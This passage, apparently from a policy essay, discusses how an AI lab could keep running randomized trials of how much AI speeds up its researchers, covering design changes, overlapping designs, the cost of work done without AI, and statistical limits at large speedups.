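Whoever decides on a redesign should see the compliance figures but not the speedup. Otherwise a lab could find flaws in the design only when it dislikes the result. METR set a good example in its second trial by publishing the raw estimates, explaining why it did not trust them and saying it would change the design. A lab should likewise be able to label a quarter "unreliable" instead of having to defend a bad number or end the program.

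Running two designs side by side makes each measurement less precise. If each design covers 2.5% of the work for a quarter, the lab would measure a true speedup of 1.5 as anything from about 1.41 to 1.60 under each, compared with 1.44 to 1.57 under a single design covering 5%. But the lab can see how the two results differ and use that to connect the old series to the new one. Without the overlap, it couldn't tell whether a jump in the measured speedup came from better AI or from the new rules.

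Leaders may also argue that working without AI has become too expensive to continue. METR notes in its survey report that randomized trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of doing tasks without AI grows. This is a problem for an outsider who pays by the hour, but a lab that fixes the share of working time spent without AI has already limited its loss.

If the speedup reached 25, a task that took 8 hours with AI would take 200 by hand. In the example lab, 5% of working time would then cover only about 130 withheld tasks a quarter, though that would still be enough to estimate the speedup at between roughly 21 and 30. But few researchers would spend five weeks doing one task by hand, and with a 20-hour limit the lab could conclude only that the speedup was at least 2.5. It would have to sample smaller tasks or raise the limit for researchers willing to work longer, and it could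 do either without ending the program.
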